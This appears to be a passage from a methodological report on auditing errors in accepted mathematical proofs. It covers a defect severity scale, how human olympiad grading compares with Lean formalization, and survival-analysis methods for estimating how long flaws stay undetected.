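| 4 | gap | the proof needs a new argument at this point | Shchur's Morse lemma bounds |
| 5 | false lemma | the proof relies on a false claim, but another route leads to the intended theorem | Roby's divided powers |
| 6 | false theorem | a counterexample lies among the cases the author meant to cover, but a corrected theorem does much the same job | two-Higgs-doublet stability |
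| 7 | lost claim | no correction saves the result for which experts accepted the paper | apparently none from formalization yet |

The misnumbered basis comes from Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FormaTheoria*, who formalized parts of the classification of finite simple groups.

The one-hour test for grade 3 borrows an idea from *SnapJudge* (2026), which uses an AI model to score flaws in proofs from machine-learning papers. To score a gap as one that a single line would close, the model has to supply the line. Its instructions read, "If you cannot write it out, this is not the right level." Without such a test, graders can easily call a step routine because they assume somebody else could do it.

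Misprints are harder to grade than they look because graders have to work out what the written proof proves. Nie and colleagues found that a textbook by Huppert misstates Dickson's theorem on certain finite groups. It puts a divisor in the wrong one of two conditions, so the printed theorem has counterexamples. If the book's proof establishes the correct conditions, this is a slip of grade 1, but if the proof arrives at the wrong ones, the theorem is false and gets grade 6. Lu and colleagues attribute one of their corrections to a typographical error, where the paper requires k ≥ md but a later step needs k ≥ 400md.

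### Which grades count as an expert miss

Experts who accept a proof vouch that the written argument, along with whatever a competent reader would fill in, establishes the intended theorem. That claim remains true if the proof has only defects of grades 1 to 3, but a defect of grade 4 or higher makes it false. Such a defect should therefore count as an expert miss, unless the experts pointed it out when they accepted the proof.

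First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, draws a similar line. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), about 30 experts graded 39 AI-written solutions as essentially flawless, requiring minor revisions, requiring major revisions, or rejected. When some referees asked where minor revisions end, the editors told them to call an error minor if they were so confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it that there would be "no need to review their correction". An audit can use the same test. If someone would have to check the repair, the original proof had a gap that the experts should have noticed.

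A grade 4 gap matters even if the theorem is true, though some mathematicians will object that a broken proof of a true theorem does little harm. Experts who overlooked the gap might equally have overlooked one in the proof of a false theorem. *EconCSLib* reports that researchers in economics and computation generally consider errors inconsequential if minor edits can repair them. That is a reasonable view of the literature, and grades 1 to 3 are largely consistent with it, but a grade 4 gap takes more than minor edits to repair.

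A high defect grade is also a poor measure of a paper's value. *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023) recounts that in 1924 Solomon Lefschetz published an incorrect proof of what is now the hard Lefschetz theorem, and that his work still founded a field.

### How other scales compare

Projects that formalize existing mathematics mostly classify defects by kind. Nie and colleagues separate errors in a statement from errors in a proof. Lu and colleagues sort defects into wrong error bounds, omitted boundary cases, and faulty side conditions. These labels help people find and fix a defect, but they don't measure its severity. For example, Nie and colleagues put the misstatement of Dickson's theorem in the same class as a definition that has M where it should have H.

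*Formal Conjectures* puts only one of its 291 misformalizations in its category for sources that contain a mathematical error or clearly don't say what their authors intended.

Scales for AI-written proofs measure severity, but they disagree about a common case, in which a proof states a true, nontrivial step without proving it. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) divides errors into fatal ones, which invalidate the proof, and recoverable ones, which a minor correction or extra justification can fix without changing the main strategy. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* has two policies, one for olympiad solutions and one for First Proof problems, that treat the unproved step in opposite ways.

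| Scale | Grade for a true, nontrivial step with no proof |
|---|---|
| First Proof, second batch | major revisions, unless the referee would trust a specialist's repair unseen |
| *AdvancedMathBench* | recoverable, if the main strategy survives |
| *One-Sided Verification*, olympiad policy | substantial |
| *One-Sided Verification*, First Proof policy | minor, if the proof gives a coherent route to the step |
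| Proposed scale | 4, an expert miss |

The more lenient policies suit a test of whether an AI system has found the right idea. An audit should be stricter because it tests whether experts were right to call the proof correct.

First Proof has no separate grade for false theorems and hardly needs one, because its contributors already had solutions to the problems. An audit does need one, because the theorems it covers may be false. *PaperFormalizer* (2026), which helps authors formalize their own papers, asks the author before making a repair that would "qualitatively change a main result". That threshold is roughly the border between grades 5 and 6.

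Auditors should also use the same scale in every round. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that First Proof scored solutions in its third batch from −1 to 1 and counted 0.5 or more as correct. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the second and third batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the rubric changed.

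### Three cases where graders could disagree

Shchur's Morse lemma bounds get grade 4, because the repair was nontrivial and the bounds still held. A grader who thought the faulty step was false rather than just unproved would choose grade 5. This wouldn't affect the flaw rate, since both grades count as misses.

For Roby's lemma, the choice matters more. He misquoted a rule that he had proved correctly elsewhere, so one grader might call the error a citation slip. Another might give it grade 5, because the misquoted rule is false and his proof relies on it. To settle this, they can put the correct rule into his proof and see whether the rest still works. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández followed a different proof, which suggests that correcting the quotation wasn't enough, although they may have just preferred that proof.

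The two-Higgs-doublet theorem fails only for borderline potentials, but it was explicitly meant to cover them. The error therefore gets grade 6, even though a physicist might want to dismiss these potentials as an edge case. It doesn't get grade 7, because Tooby-Smith's corrected test serves the same purpose.

### Gaps that an AI system repairs quickly

On July 31, 2026, Haruhisa Enomoto asked GPT-5.6-Sol to formalize an algebra paper he had written with several AI systems. The next day, the work exposed gaps in two of the proofs that several AI reviews had missed (Enomoto 2026, *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories*). GPT-5.6-Sol repaired both proofs, apparently within the week. No named expert had accepted the paper, so these aren't late-exposed errors, but auditors will probably find similar gaps in accepted proofs.

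An AI system's ability to close a gap in an afternoon should not make the gap minor. Otherwise, the flaw rate would fall with every new model, even if experts read no more carefully than before. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts confirmed 26 errors in AI-written proofs, and the AI then produced proofs without errors for all 26. A rule that excused whatever AI can repair would leave all 26 errors out of the flaw rate.

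The grade should therefore depend on what the written proof lacks, and the one-hour test should always exclude AI help. Auditors can record the repair effort separately:

- who or what made the repair, including the model and version
- hours of human work, computing cost and number of attempts
- how much of the written proof changed, and whether the repair needed a result that the paper doesn't cite
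- whether anyone had to check the repair, and how long that took

They also need to record the repair itself. The grading rules in *ProofLoom* (2026), a system for formalizing research on optimization, give full marks for a corrected result only if the record contains the original claim, its defect, the corrected claim, the relationship between the two, and a complete proof. Without such records, repairs can be hard to trace. Nie and colleagues' software fixed most of the defects automatically and recorded the fixes only in its execution logs, so the team may not have recovered all of them.

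### A faulty lemma that several papers use

The theorem that Lu and colleagues formalized exists because an earlier one had a gap. The earlier theorem was about the low-degree test, a way for a referee to check the answers of two separated provers. The gap affected four later results, including the original proof of MIP\* = RE, a landmark theorem about what such a referee can verify. Researchers then introduced a weaker test, which was enough to recover two of the four. They apparently found the gap without Lean, but an audit could easily find a similar one.

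If four papers cite a faulty lemma from an earlier paper, the auditors should count one miss, for the earlier paper, and mark the four later papers as having an inherited defect, because referees don't usually vouch for cited theorems. A later paper has its own defect if it misquotes the lemma or applies it where its conditions don't hold.

They should still grade the damage to each later paper. One may need only a weaker version of the lemma, while another may lose its main theorem. There may also be no damage. For example, Nie and colleagues found that a lemma by Peterfalvi omits the condition that a certain group has odd order, but the order is already odd where he uses the lemma. A published audit could then report "one faulty lemma, four papers affected, two recovered with a weaker lemma", which is more useful than either "one error" or "five errors".

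### Two graders who don't know the verdict

Two specialists should grade each defect independently, without knowing who wrote the proof. First Proof gave its AI-written solutions animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and only the editors knew which system had produced each one. *IMProofBench* (2025), another test of research-level proofs, shuffles the aliases differently for each grader. It also lets graders record the conventions they adopt, so that they treat later proofs the same way.

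The experts' verdict is harder to hide, because an audit covers accepted proofs and anyone who knows this knows the verdict. The auditors could mix in some rejected proofs and tell the graders so. Graders may also recognise a well-known paper, and they should say so if they do.

Each of the two graders first sees the written proof and the suspect step, and tries to fill in that step. The auditors show them the repair only after this attempt, because a step often looks obvious once someone has explained it. If the two grades differ, a third specialist decides.

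An AI model could give an extra opinion, but it shouldn't replace either specialist. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that its AI grader often treated a fatal gap as a missing justification. The grader was built on OpenAI's o3 and had its highest error rate, 28.9%, on solutions o3 had written. In *SnapJudge*'s validation, GPT-5.6 Sol reported a severity of at least 5 out of 10 for 12 of the 17 proofs that reviewers had called flawed, and for two of the 13 they had called correct.

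The auditors should publish how often the two specialists agreed. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two graders who call almost everything minor will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases where the graders agreed, and p_e is the share where they would be expected to agree if each had handed out their own verdicts at random, keeping the total of each verdict the same. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

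Suppose two graders look at 70 proofs with defects. Both call 14 of the defects expert misses and 48 minor. Only the first grader calls another five expert misses, and only the second calls another three expert misses. They agree on 62 of the 70, or 89%, but chance alone would give 62% agreement, so κ is 0.70. That is decent agreement, though a third specialist still has to settle the other eight cases.

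### How the cut-off changes the flaw rate

Suppose those 70 proofs came from an audit of 100, and the other 30 had no defects. The third specialist decides that four of the eight disputed cases are misses, which makes 18 in total. The final grades are:

| Worst defect | Proofs | Flaw rate if this grade and above count |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30 | – |
| 1, slip | 24 | 70% |
| 2, trivial assumption or edge case | 16 | 46% |
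| 3, omitted step | 12 | 30% |
| 4, gap | 8 | 18% |
| 5, false lemma | 5 | 10% |
| 6, false theorem | 4 | 5% |
| 7, lost claim | 1 | 1% |

The flaw rate for the same 100 proofs ranges from 1% to 70%, depending on the cut-off. At the proposed cut-off it is 18%, and moving the cut-off by one grade changes it to 30% or 10%. The graders' disagreements affect the rate less, because it would stay between 14% and 22% however the third specialist ruled.

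Auditors should therefore fix the cut-off before they see any grades, and publish the whole table along with the main figure. A reader who cares only whether the theorems are true can then use the 5%, and a journal editor deciding how carefully to check proofs can use the 18%.

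## Where human graders and formal checking disagree on olympiad proofs

When a formalization fails, auditors often can't tell whether the proof or the formalizer is at fault. They could find out how often each is at fault by first checking proofs short enough for people to settle every dispute. Problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, suit this well. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) counted the words and symbols in one set of human solutions to the six 2025 problems, and the longest solution had 639. Most problems use elementary concepts that Lean can already express, such as whole numbers, polynomials and triangles. Graders also follow an agreed marking scheme.

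### Marks out of seven

Each IMO problem is worth seven marks, and the marking scheme sets out how many to give for partial progress. In the first problem of the 2026 contest, 2026 whole numbers greater than 1 are on a blackboard. A move takes two numbers m and n, both greater than 1, and replaces them with

gcd(m, n) and lcm(m, n)/gcd(m, n)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor and lcm the least common multiple. For example, 12 and 18 become 6 and 6, which then become 6 and 1. Contestants have to prove that the moves always end with exactly one number greater than 1, and that this number doesn't depend on which moves were chosen.

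One solution considers each prime p separately. If p has exponent a in m and b in n, then its exponents in the two new numbers are min(a, b) and |a − b|. This is a step of Euclid's algorithm, so the gcd of all the exponents of p on the board never changes. At the end only one number greater than 1 is left, and its exponent of p equals that gcd.

Suppose a contestant proves that a sequence of moves ends and names the right invariant, but doesn't prove that the invariant stays constant. A marking scheme might give three marks for proving that the moves end, two for naming the invariant and two for proving that it stays constant, so this solution would get five out of seven. In Lean, the full theorem would remain unproved. A formalizer could state the two parts as separate theorems and prove the first, but would get no credit for naming the invariant without the second proof.

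Partial credit also affects reported results. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reports that its system solved five of the six 2025 problems, an accuracy of about 85.7%. Five out of six is 83.3%, so the higher figure is probably 36 of the 42 marks, including one for an incomplete answer to the sixth problem.

Graders don't always agree on marks. *RefGrader* (2025) collected 90 solutions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to IMO shortlist problems and had people grade them on a four-point scale, because marks out of seven were more likely to be inconsistent.

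Auditors need a cut-off to compare marks with Lean's result, and full marks is the natural choice. A grader who gives six out of seven has usually noticed a small flaw, so it would be unfair to count that flaw as missed. Auditors should also keep the graders' comments, since the mark alone doesn't identify the flaw.

### Four possible outcomes

Grading one solution both ways can end in four ways:

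| | Lean accepts a complete formalization | Nobody completes a formalization |
|---|---|---|
| **Full marks** | agreement that the proof is sound | disagreement |
| **Marks deducted** | disagreement | agreement that something is wrong, though perhaps not about what |

Each disagreement has several possible causes:

| Disagreement | Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks, no Lean proof | graders missed a real gap | ask them to justify the step, or prove that it fails |
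| | graders saw the gap and allowed it | read their comments |
| | the formalizer lacked skill or time | give the step to another formalizer |
| | the Lean statement is false or too strong | compare it with the problem and look for counterexamples |
| Lean proof, marks deducted | the formalizer or a tactic filled the gap | match the two proofs step by step |
| | the Lean statement is easier than the problem | compare it with the problem |
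| | graders penalised unclear writing | read their comments |
| | graders rejected a valid step | show them the Lean proof of that step |

Only a real gap that the graders missed is an expert miss.

Lean tactics can fill gaps in a proof without anyone intending it. *LeanTutor* (2026) tested an AI tutor on faulty student proofs, some of which skipped a step, and excluded those where the skipped step caused no error in Lean. A human grader might well have deducted marks for them. Unclear writing is another plausible cause of disagreement. Asher (2025) started a thread on the Lean community's forum, *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, about the solutions OpenAI had published from its model to the 2025 problems. One participant had seen people say they would take points off a student proof written in that style because it was so confusing.

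*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has a good rule for deciding whether a suspected error is in the original proof or came from rewriting it. Its system rewrites a proof in a more structured form and checks the result. An AI judge then reviews each suspected error, and can blame the rewriting only by quoting the passage of the original proof that supplies the missing reasoning. Human auditors could adopt the same rule.

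### The nearest evidence

No published study seems to have formalized a complete set of human-graded olympiad solutions. In the forum discussion, someone asked how hard it would be to autoformalize one of OpenAI's solutions, but nobody there reported trying. *Aristotle* (2025) describes Lean proofs of most of the 2025 problems. People translated the problem statements by hand, and the AI system then found its own proofs, so these proofs don't show whether OpenAI's solutions are correct.

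*Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer with the 2026 problems. In this system, an AI model writes a solution, other models translate the problem and prove it in Lean, and failures go back for correction. The system produced a Lean proof for all six problems. Leang and colleagues also had Codex and a former IMO medallist mark the written solutions. But the system kept revising each solution until Lean accepted a proof, so this set can't show how graders treat solutions that fail in Lean.

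The written solution to the second problem contains a step that is tedious for graders to check but easy to check in Lean. The solution uses coordinates to turn a triangle problem into algebra, then relies on an identity in seven variables, which it introduces with only the words "after collecting terms". The identity is correct, but checking it by hand takes about a page. A busy grader could easily accept it without checking, and would then also accept a version with one wrong coefficient. In Lean, the `ring` tactic can prove the identity automatically.

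Leang and colleagues found that the written explanations did not always match the formal proofs, even when Lean had accepted those proofs. They added another AI judge to check for mismatches.

The best data on both kinds of disagreement come from harder problems. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) evaluated entries to a contest on formulas for constants such as π. The eight problems that the organisers had already solved drew 137 entries, nearly all of them probably written with help from AI systems. Mathematicians judged the written proofs, and a separate Lean expert judged the Lean code. Forty-three entries had Lean code without `sorry` or added axioms. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages, assuming that its three categories (correct Lean, correct written proof only, and neither) don't overlap.

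| | Code judged correct | Code not judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Written proof judged correct** | 14 | 7 |
| **Written proof not judged correct** | 11 | 11 |

The two verdicts agree on 25 of the 43 entries, or 58%. Chance would produce about 50% agreement, so Cohen's κ is only 0.17. The real disagreement may be greater, because the reviewers discussed entries that included Lean code before settling their verdicts. They also used AI summaries and Codex, and only one person evaluated each part.

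Many of these disagreements probably involve no mistake. Someone may submit a complete Lean proof with a sketchy write-up, or a good write-up with only part of it formalized. Still, 11 of the 25 entries with correct code had a written proof that the reviewers didn't judge correct. This is a good reason not to treat OpenAI's 300 formalized manuscripts as 300 correct written proofs.

People also find errors that a partial formalization missed. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* describes AI-written solutions to some number theory conjectures, which its system had formalized only to a limited extent. Human experts later found some of the solutions incorrect.

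### Sound proofs that fail in Lean

Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) provide early evidence in *FATE* that a missing Lean proof often reflects a model's poor Lean skills. They gave AI models 100 algebra problems at roughly graduate-course level. The models usually wrote an informal proof first and then tried to formalize it. Experts judged DeepSeek-R1's informal proof correct for 71 of the problems, but the model produced no valid Lean proof for any of them in 64 attempts each. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained specifically for Lean, wrote 39 correct informal proofs and proved three problems in Lean.

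Jiang and colleagues then examined the failed Lean attempts that followed a correct informal proof:

| Error in the Lean attempt | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| poor command of Lean | 36 of 39 | 70 of 71 |
| invented or misused Mathlib theorem | 35 of 39 | 70 of 71 |
| departure from the informal proof | 3 of 39 | 0 of 71 |

Most attempts had more than one kind of error. In one of the rare cases where the Lean attempt departed from the informal proof, the problem was to show that the sine of 1° is algebraic, that is, a root of a polynomial with rational coefficients. The informal proof correctly used roots of unity, but the Lean attempt relied on the false claim that the real numbers are a finite extension of the rationals. An auditor who saw only the Lean code could have wrongly attributed this error to the informal proof.

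Formalizing exposed at least one real mistake. While counting the elements of a group, DeepSeek-R1 left out those whose order is a composite number. It found the omission when it tried to write the count in Lean, and corrected the informal proof.

These are algebra problems, and the models are now old, but newer systems still fail on sound proofs. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a Lean-based system on 137 student proofs, also judged by experts. Of the 56 proofs the experts considered fully correct, the system reported an error in 11 and called another four incomplete, a total of 27%. A skilled formalizer with more time should do better, but even a much lower rate would produce more false alarms than real flaws if few accepted proofs are flawed. The study uses the experts' judgement as ground truth, so it can't measure how often they were wrong.

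Leang and colleagues' results suggest that trying again after a rejected proof matters more than it used to. They tested two AI provers on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American contest with numerical answers. Both eventually proved all 30, but one had at least one proof rejected on 58% of the problems, and the other on 83%. Some rejections came from wrong answers, but the most common errors were unfinished goals for one prover and, for the other, mismatched types, the labels Lean uses to distinguish, say, a natural number from a real number.

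On the 2026 IMO problems, the system solved only one of the six when it made 8 to 16 independent attempts at each without using Lean's error messages. It solved all six when it used the messages to correct its work. Auditors who stopped after 16 independent attempts would therefore have recorded five failures on problems that could be proved in Lean.

Some formalizations of true olympiad theorems remain unfinished. *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) describes an AI-written formalization of the 2009 IMO grasshopper problem that still has unproved steps.

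### Lean statements that are too easy

A misformalized statement can make a bad solution look correct. Leang and colleagues measured this by switching off the AI judge that compares each Lean statement with the original problem. Without the judge, the system produced Lean proofs for 11 of the 30 AIME problems, and five of the 11 certified a wrong answer. Three of the five proved a weaker goal or one with the answer built in. The fourth left out an essential part of the problem, and the fifth mistranslated the geometry.

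People make similar mistakes. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026), one participant had to solve 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15), that is, to find every x for which 12x − 9 is a multiple of 15. The participant proved in Lean that every solution has the form 5n + 2, but never stated or proved that every number of this form is a solution. Lean accepted the proof of the first claim, but a human grader marked the work incorrect.

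AI translations of contest problems into Lean are too unreliable to use unchecked. For *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Lean experts reviewed translations from three systems and found between 46% and 88% of them accurate, depending on the system and the version of the dataset. An AI checker gave much higher accuracy figures. However, the same Lean statement can be used for every solution to an olympiad problem. Auditors with 90 solutions to six problems would have only six main statements to review, so several people could check each one.

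### From olympiads to research

Research proofs have the same possible causes of disagreement, and the same methods can distinguish them, but the rates probably differ. Suppose a formalizer has a 1% chance of failing on each sound step, independent of the other steps. The formalizer would then fail on 18% of sound proofs with 20 steps and more than 99% of those with 500. Auditors of research proofs will therefore need more time, and more than one formalizer, to avoid blaming authors for such failures.

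Research proofs also depend far more on the literature than olympiad proofs do. Jiang and colleagues included a harder set of 100 problems, at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam, and 38 of them needed definitions that Mathlib lacked. Experts judged 33 of DeepSeek-R1's informal proofs correct, but no model produced a valid Lean proof of any of these problems. Newer models would probably do much better, but olympiad problems would barely test their ability to formalize proofs of this kind.

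Olympiad graders have an easier job than referees of research papers. They know the theorem is true, they have a marking scheme, and they usually have a correct solution. Referees have none of these advantages, so olympiad graders probably miss fewer flaws. Auditors shouldn't use the olympiad miss rate to estimate the rate for research papers.

A trial on olympiad solutions would still be a sensible first step. *RefGrader*'s 90 solutions look suitable because they include both good and faulty ones, and people have already graded them and labelled the errors. Formalizers who haven't seen the marks could work through all 90, and specialists could then settle every disagreement. If the formalizers failed on many sound solutions, the auditors would need to improve their methods before moving on to research proofs.

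When experts accept a research proof, they could write a rough substitute for a marking scheme, listing the steps the proof depends on and any gaps they noticed but considered routine. If a formalizer later got stuck at one of those gaps, the auditors would know that the experts had seen it.

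## How to measure the lag between acceptance and exposure

The lag between experts accepting a flawed proof and the discovery of its flaw depends mostly on when somebody formalized the proof. It is therefore a poor measure of how well the experts read the proof, even though a long lag looks bad for them and a short one looks reassuring.

### Waits that aren't over yet

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, such as the time until a patient dies. Many waits are still unfinished when a study ends. Dropping them removes the slowest cases and makes the typical wait look too short.

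The lag starts on the day a proof is accepted and ends on the day of exposure, when someone working on the formalization shows that a step doesn't follow. The day Lean first rejected the step doesn't count as exposure, because the formalizer may have been at fault. If nobody has finished formalizing a proof when the auditors stop collecting data, the proof is censored, meaning the auditors know only that the lag for any flaw in it is longer than the time since acceptance.

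The survival function S(t) is the share of accepted proofs in which formalization has exposed no flaw by time t. The usual way to estimate it is the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each proof for as long as the auditors could watch it. Suppose they follow 100 proofs, and formalizers expose two flaws in the first six months. Experts accepted 48 of the other proofs only six months ago, so there is no later information about those. Among the remaining 50, formalizers expose one more flaw in the next six months. Then

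S(12) = (1 − 2/100) × (1 − 1/50) ≈ 0.96

so about 4% of accepted proofs have a flaw that comes out within a year. Dividing three by 100 would give only 3%, because it treats the 48 recent proofs as if they had already passed a full year.

### Why the flaw rate and the lag are hard to separate

Patients all die eventually, but a sound proof never has a flaw to expose. Statisticians have a model for this, the mixture cure model, which they developed for diseases that some patients never get again. If p is the share of accepted proofs that are flawed, and S_u(t) is the share of those flawed proofs still unexposed at time t, then

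S(t) = (1 − p) + p·S_u(t)

S_u and S both start at 1. As formalizers work through the flawed proofs, S_u falls towards zero and S levels off at 1 − p. Auditors who waited long enough could read the flaw rate off this plateau.

Early on, sound and flawed proofs look exactly alike if nobody has formalized them. Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, make the same point about cured patients and patients who haven't relapsed yet. The table shows the share of all accepted proofs with an exposed flaw under three assumptions, each with lags spread evenly over the stated period.

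| Months since acceptance | 5% flawed, lags of 0–12 months | 10% flawed, lags of 0–24 months | 20% flawed, lags of 0–48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 12 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 18 | 5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 24 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 48 | 5% | 10% | 20% |

The columns are identical for the first year, although the flaw rate in the last column is four times that in the first column. Only more time or outside information about the lags can distinguish the three assumptions. A larger sample wouldn't help, since all three predict the same first-year data.

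If the auditors end the study too early, the apparent plateau is too high and they underestimate p. Yuen and Musta suggest that a study has run long enough in practice when less than, say, 1% of the eventual events are still to come, and they offer a statistical test for this. The test assumes that late events become steadily rarer, which may well be false for formalization, because a better AI system released in the third year could expose a burst of old errors.

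Putter and Andersen (2026) show in *No cure for cure models* that a plateau can be badly misleading. They simulated 5,000 waiting times in which everybody eventually had the event, but the risk rose and fell in waves. When they cut off the data between times 2 and 3, the curves flattened and the model estimated that about 55% would never have the event. Standard tests indicated that the plateau was real and the follow-up sufficient. When they extended the same data to between times 6 and 7, the tests gave the same result, and the estimate dropped to 25%, still well above the true figure of zero. Exposures of flawed proofs could easily come in similar waves, one for each generation of formalization tools.

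### When something else stops the clock

A reader may find an error in an accepted proof before formalization exposes it, or someone may complete a faithful formalization and find nothing wrong. Statisticians call these competing events. Treating them as censoring would be a mistake, because Kaplan–Meier assumes that a censored proof is as likely to be exposed later as one still under observation. A proof that has been faithfully formalized has no flaw left to expose, and one in which a reader has found an error is certainly flawed.

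Treating proofs that formalizers have found sound as censored can greatly inflate the estimated flaw rate. Suppose formalizers finish 80 of 100 accepted proofs in the first year and find them all sound, then finish the other 20 in the second year and find five flawed. The flaw rate is 5%, but auditors who had treated the 80 sound proofs as censored would count five flaws among 20 proofs and report 25%.

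A better method is to track every outcome together. At each point in time, the auditors report the share of proofs in which formalization has exposed a flaw, the share in which a reader found one first, the share that passed, and the share still open. These shares add up to 100%. Putter and Andersen recommend the same approach in medicine. In their example of 1,406 leukaemia patients who had bone marrow transplants, 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. A cure model that treated the deaths without relapse as censoring gave a relapse chance of roughly 13% and 16% in two age groups, while tracking both outcomes gave about 11% and 14%.

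They would rarely use cure models for patients, partly because nobody is immune to death. This objection is weaker for proofs. A sound proof stays sound, and a faithful formalization can show that it is, whereas a doctor usually can't be certain that a patient is cured. Their warning about false plateaus still applies.

### Why lists of exposed errors make lags look short

Nobody has a registry of accepted proofs yet, so the available data are lists of known errors. A flawed proof joins such a list only after someone exposes its error, which means the cases with the longest lags are missing. This problem, called right truncation, is worse than censoring, because auditors with censored data at least know which accepted proofs have had no error exposed so far.

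Doctors faced this problem when they studied AIDS caused by blood transfusions. As *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* explains, they wanted to measure the time from a contaminated transfusion to the first symptoms, but could identify only the patients who fell ill before the study ended.

To see the size of the bias, suppose experts accept 20 flawed proofs on 1 January and another 20 on 1 July. The lags are spread evenly over 0 to 24 months, so the true mean is 12 months. On 31 December, someone lists the errors exposed so far.

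| Accepted | Flawed proofs | Months available | Exposed by 31 December | Their mean lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 20 | 12 | 10 | 6 months |
| 1 July | 20 | 6 | 5 | 3 months |
| Both dates | 40 | – | 15 | 5 months |

Every date on the list is correct, but the list's mean lag is less than half the true mean. The bias gets worse if the number of proofs is growing. With 40 flawed proofs in July instead of 20, the mean on the list would fall to 4.5 months even though errors were found no faster. Because so many AI-written proofs are recent, lists of their errors are likely to understate the lag badly.

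Epidemiologists have measured the same effect. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) report in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* that ignoring truncation in a fast-growing epidemic can make the average delay look up to 50% too short. They cite an early estimate of the time from COVID-19 infection to symptoms, which rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days after correction. With the correction, the suggested quarantine would have been 14 days instead of ten.

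### Correcting the list

The standard correction compares each lag only with the lags that could have appeared on the list. Let f(t) be the probability density of a lag t, and F(a) the chance that a flaw comes out within a months. If a proof was a months old when the list closed, its contribution to the likelihood is

f(t) / F(a)

instead of f(t) alone. The analyst multiplies these contributions together and picks the lag distribution that makes the product largest. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* applies this kind of correction to reports of drug side effects, a close parallel because nobody files a report on a patient who hasn't had the reaction yet.

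Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, also describe a version that assumes no particular shape for the distribution and runs the Kaplan–Meier method backwards in time. On the list above, ten of the 15 lags (67%) are under six months. But the July proofs could not have shown a longer lag, so they can't help to compare short lags with long ones. Among the January proofs, five of the ten lags are under six months, so the corrected estimate is that half of all lags up to 12 months are shorter than six, which is the true share.

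The correction can't go further than that. No proof on the list was more than 12 months old, so the corrected mean is six months, for lags of up to a year, and the longer lags remain invisible. Assuming that lags are spread evenly from 0 to some maximum θ doesn't help either. In that case f(t) is 1/θ and F(a) is a/θ, so that

f(t) / F(a) = 1/a

and θ cancels out. Any maximum from 12 months upwards fits the list equally well. A more flexible curve might produce a definite answer, but Seaman and colleagues warn that such answers depend on extending the curve beyond the data, where nobody can check its fit.

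Reporting-delay models start from the other end. They use a delay distribution to estimate how many cases have happened but not yet reached the records. Seaman and colleagues mention an early application by Cox and Medley, who studied how long AIDS diagnoses took to reach a disease surveillance centre. If auditors somehow knew that a quarter of flaws come out within six months and half within 12, they could estimate the total number of flawed proofs as

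10/0.5 + 5/0.25 = 40

which is correct. If they wrongly believed that lags are spread evenly over 0 to 12 months, they would get 10/1 + 5/0.5 = 20 from the same list. The delay distribution has to come from somewhere, and older proofs are a poor guide when formalization keeps getting faster.

Charniga and colleagues advise publishing estimates both with and without the correction for truncation, along with their uncertainty. Auditors of proofs should do the same with any list of exposed errors. A registry would turn the missing cases into censored ones, which are easier to handle.

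### What the lag mostly measures

The lag has two parts: the wait until someone starts formalizing the proof, and the time from then until the flaw is found. The first part can be far longer. Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in May 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that the computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed formalizing it a decade later, and that Buzzard's community project began in 2024. The Claude run that completed a formalization lasted from August 7 to August 17, 2026. The complete formalization therefore came more than 31 years after the proof was published, and the successful run took about 0.1% of that time.

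The average lag depends on how quickly formalizers work, and it can stay the same even when experts check more carefully. Suppose experts accept 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are flawed, and each year formalizers pick 5% of the remaining proofs at random. Flawed proofs then wait an average of 20 years. If better tools let formalizers pick 50% a year, the average falls to two years, although the experts have done nothing differently. If formalizers still pick 5% a year but the experts are twice as careful and let through only 50 flawed proofs, the average is still 20 years.

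The available evidence fits the view that the lag depends partly on the tools used for formalization. *The Next Web* reported that a mathematician held a five-year grant for the Fermat formalization that Claude completed. *LeanMarathon* (2026) compares its own system with Aristotle on the same two papers. Aristotle ran for 40 hours on the first and left two `sorry`s at the deepest parts of the proof. It ran for 24 hours on the second and left the only theorem unproved. LeanMarathon finished both, though an earlier version had left 26 `sorry`s in the first paper. If one of those unproved parts had contained a flaw, the lag would have depended on which system, or even which version, the auditors used.

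The human-written cases fit the same pattern. Roby's error, the two-Higgs-doublet error and the slips in the *Annals* theorems were all found in the mid-2020s, however old the papers were, because that is when people were formalizing. This evidence is only suggestive, since there are few cases and the list is truncated.

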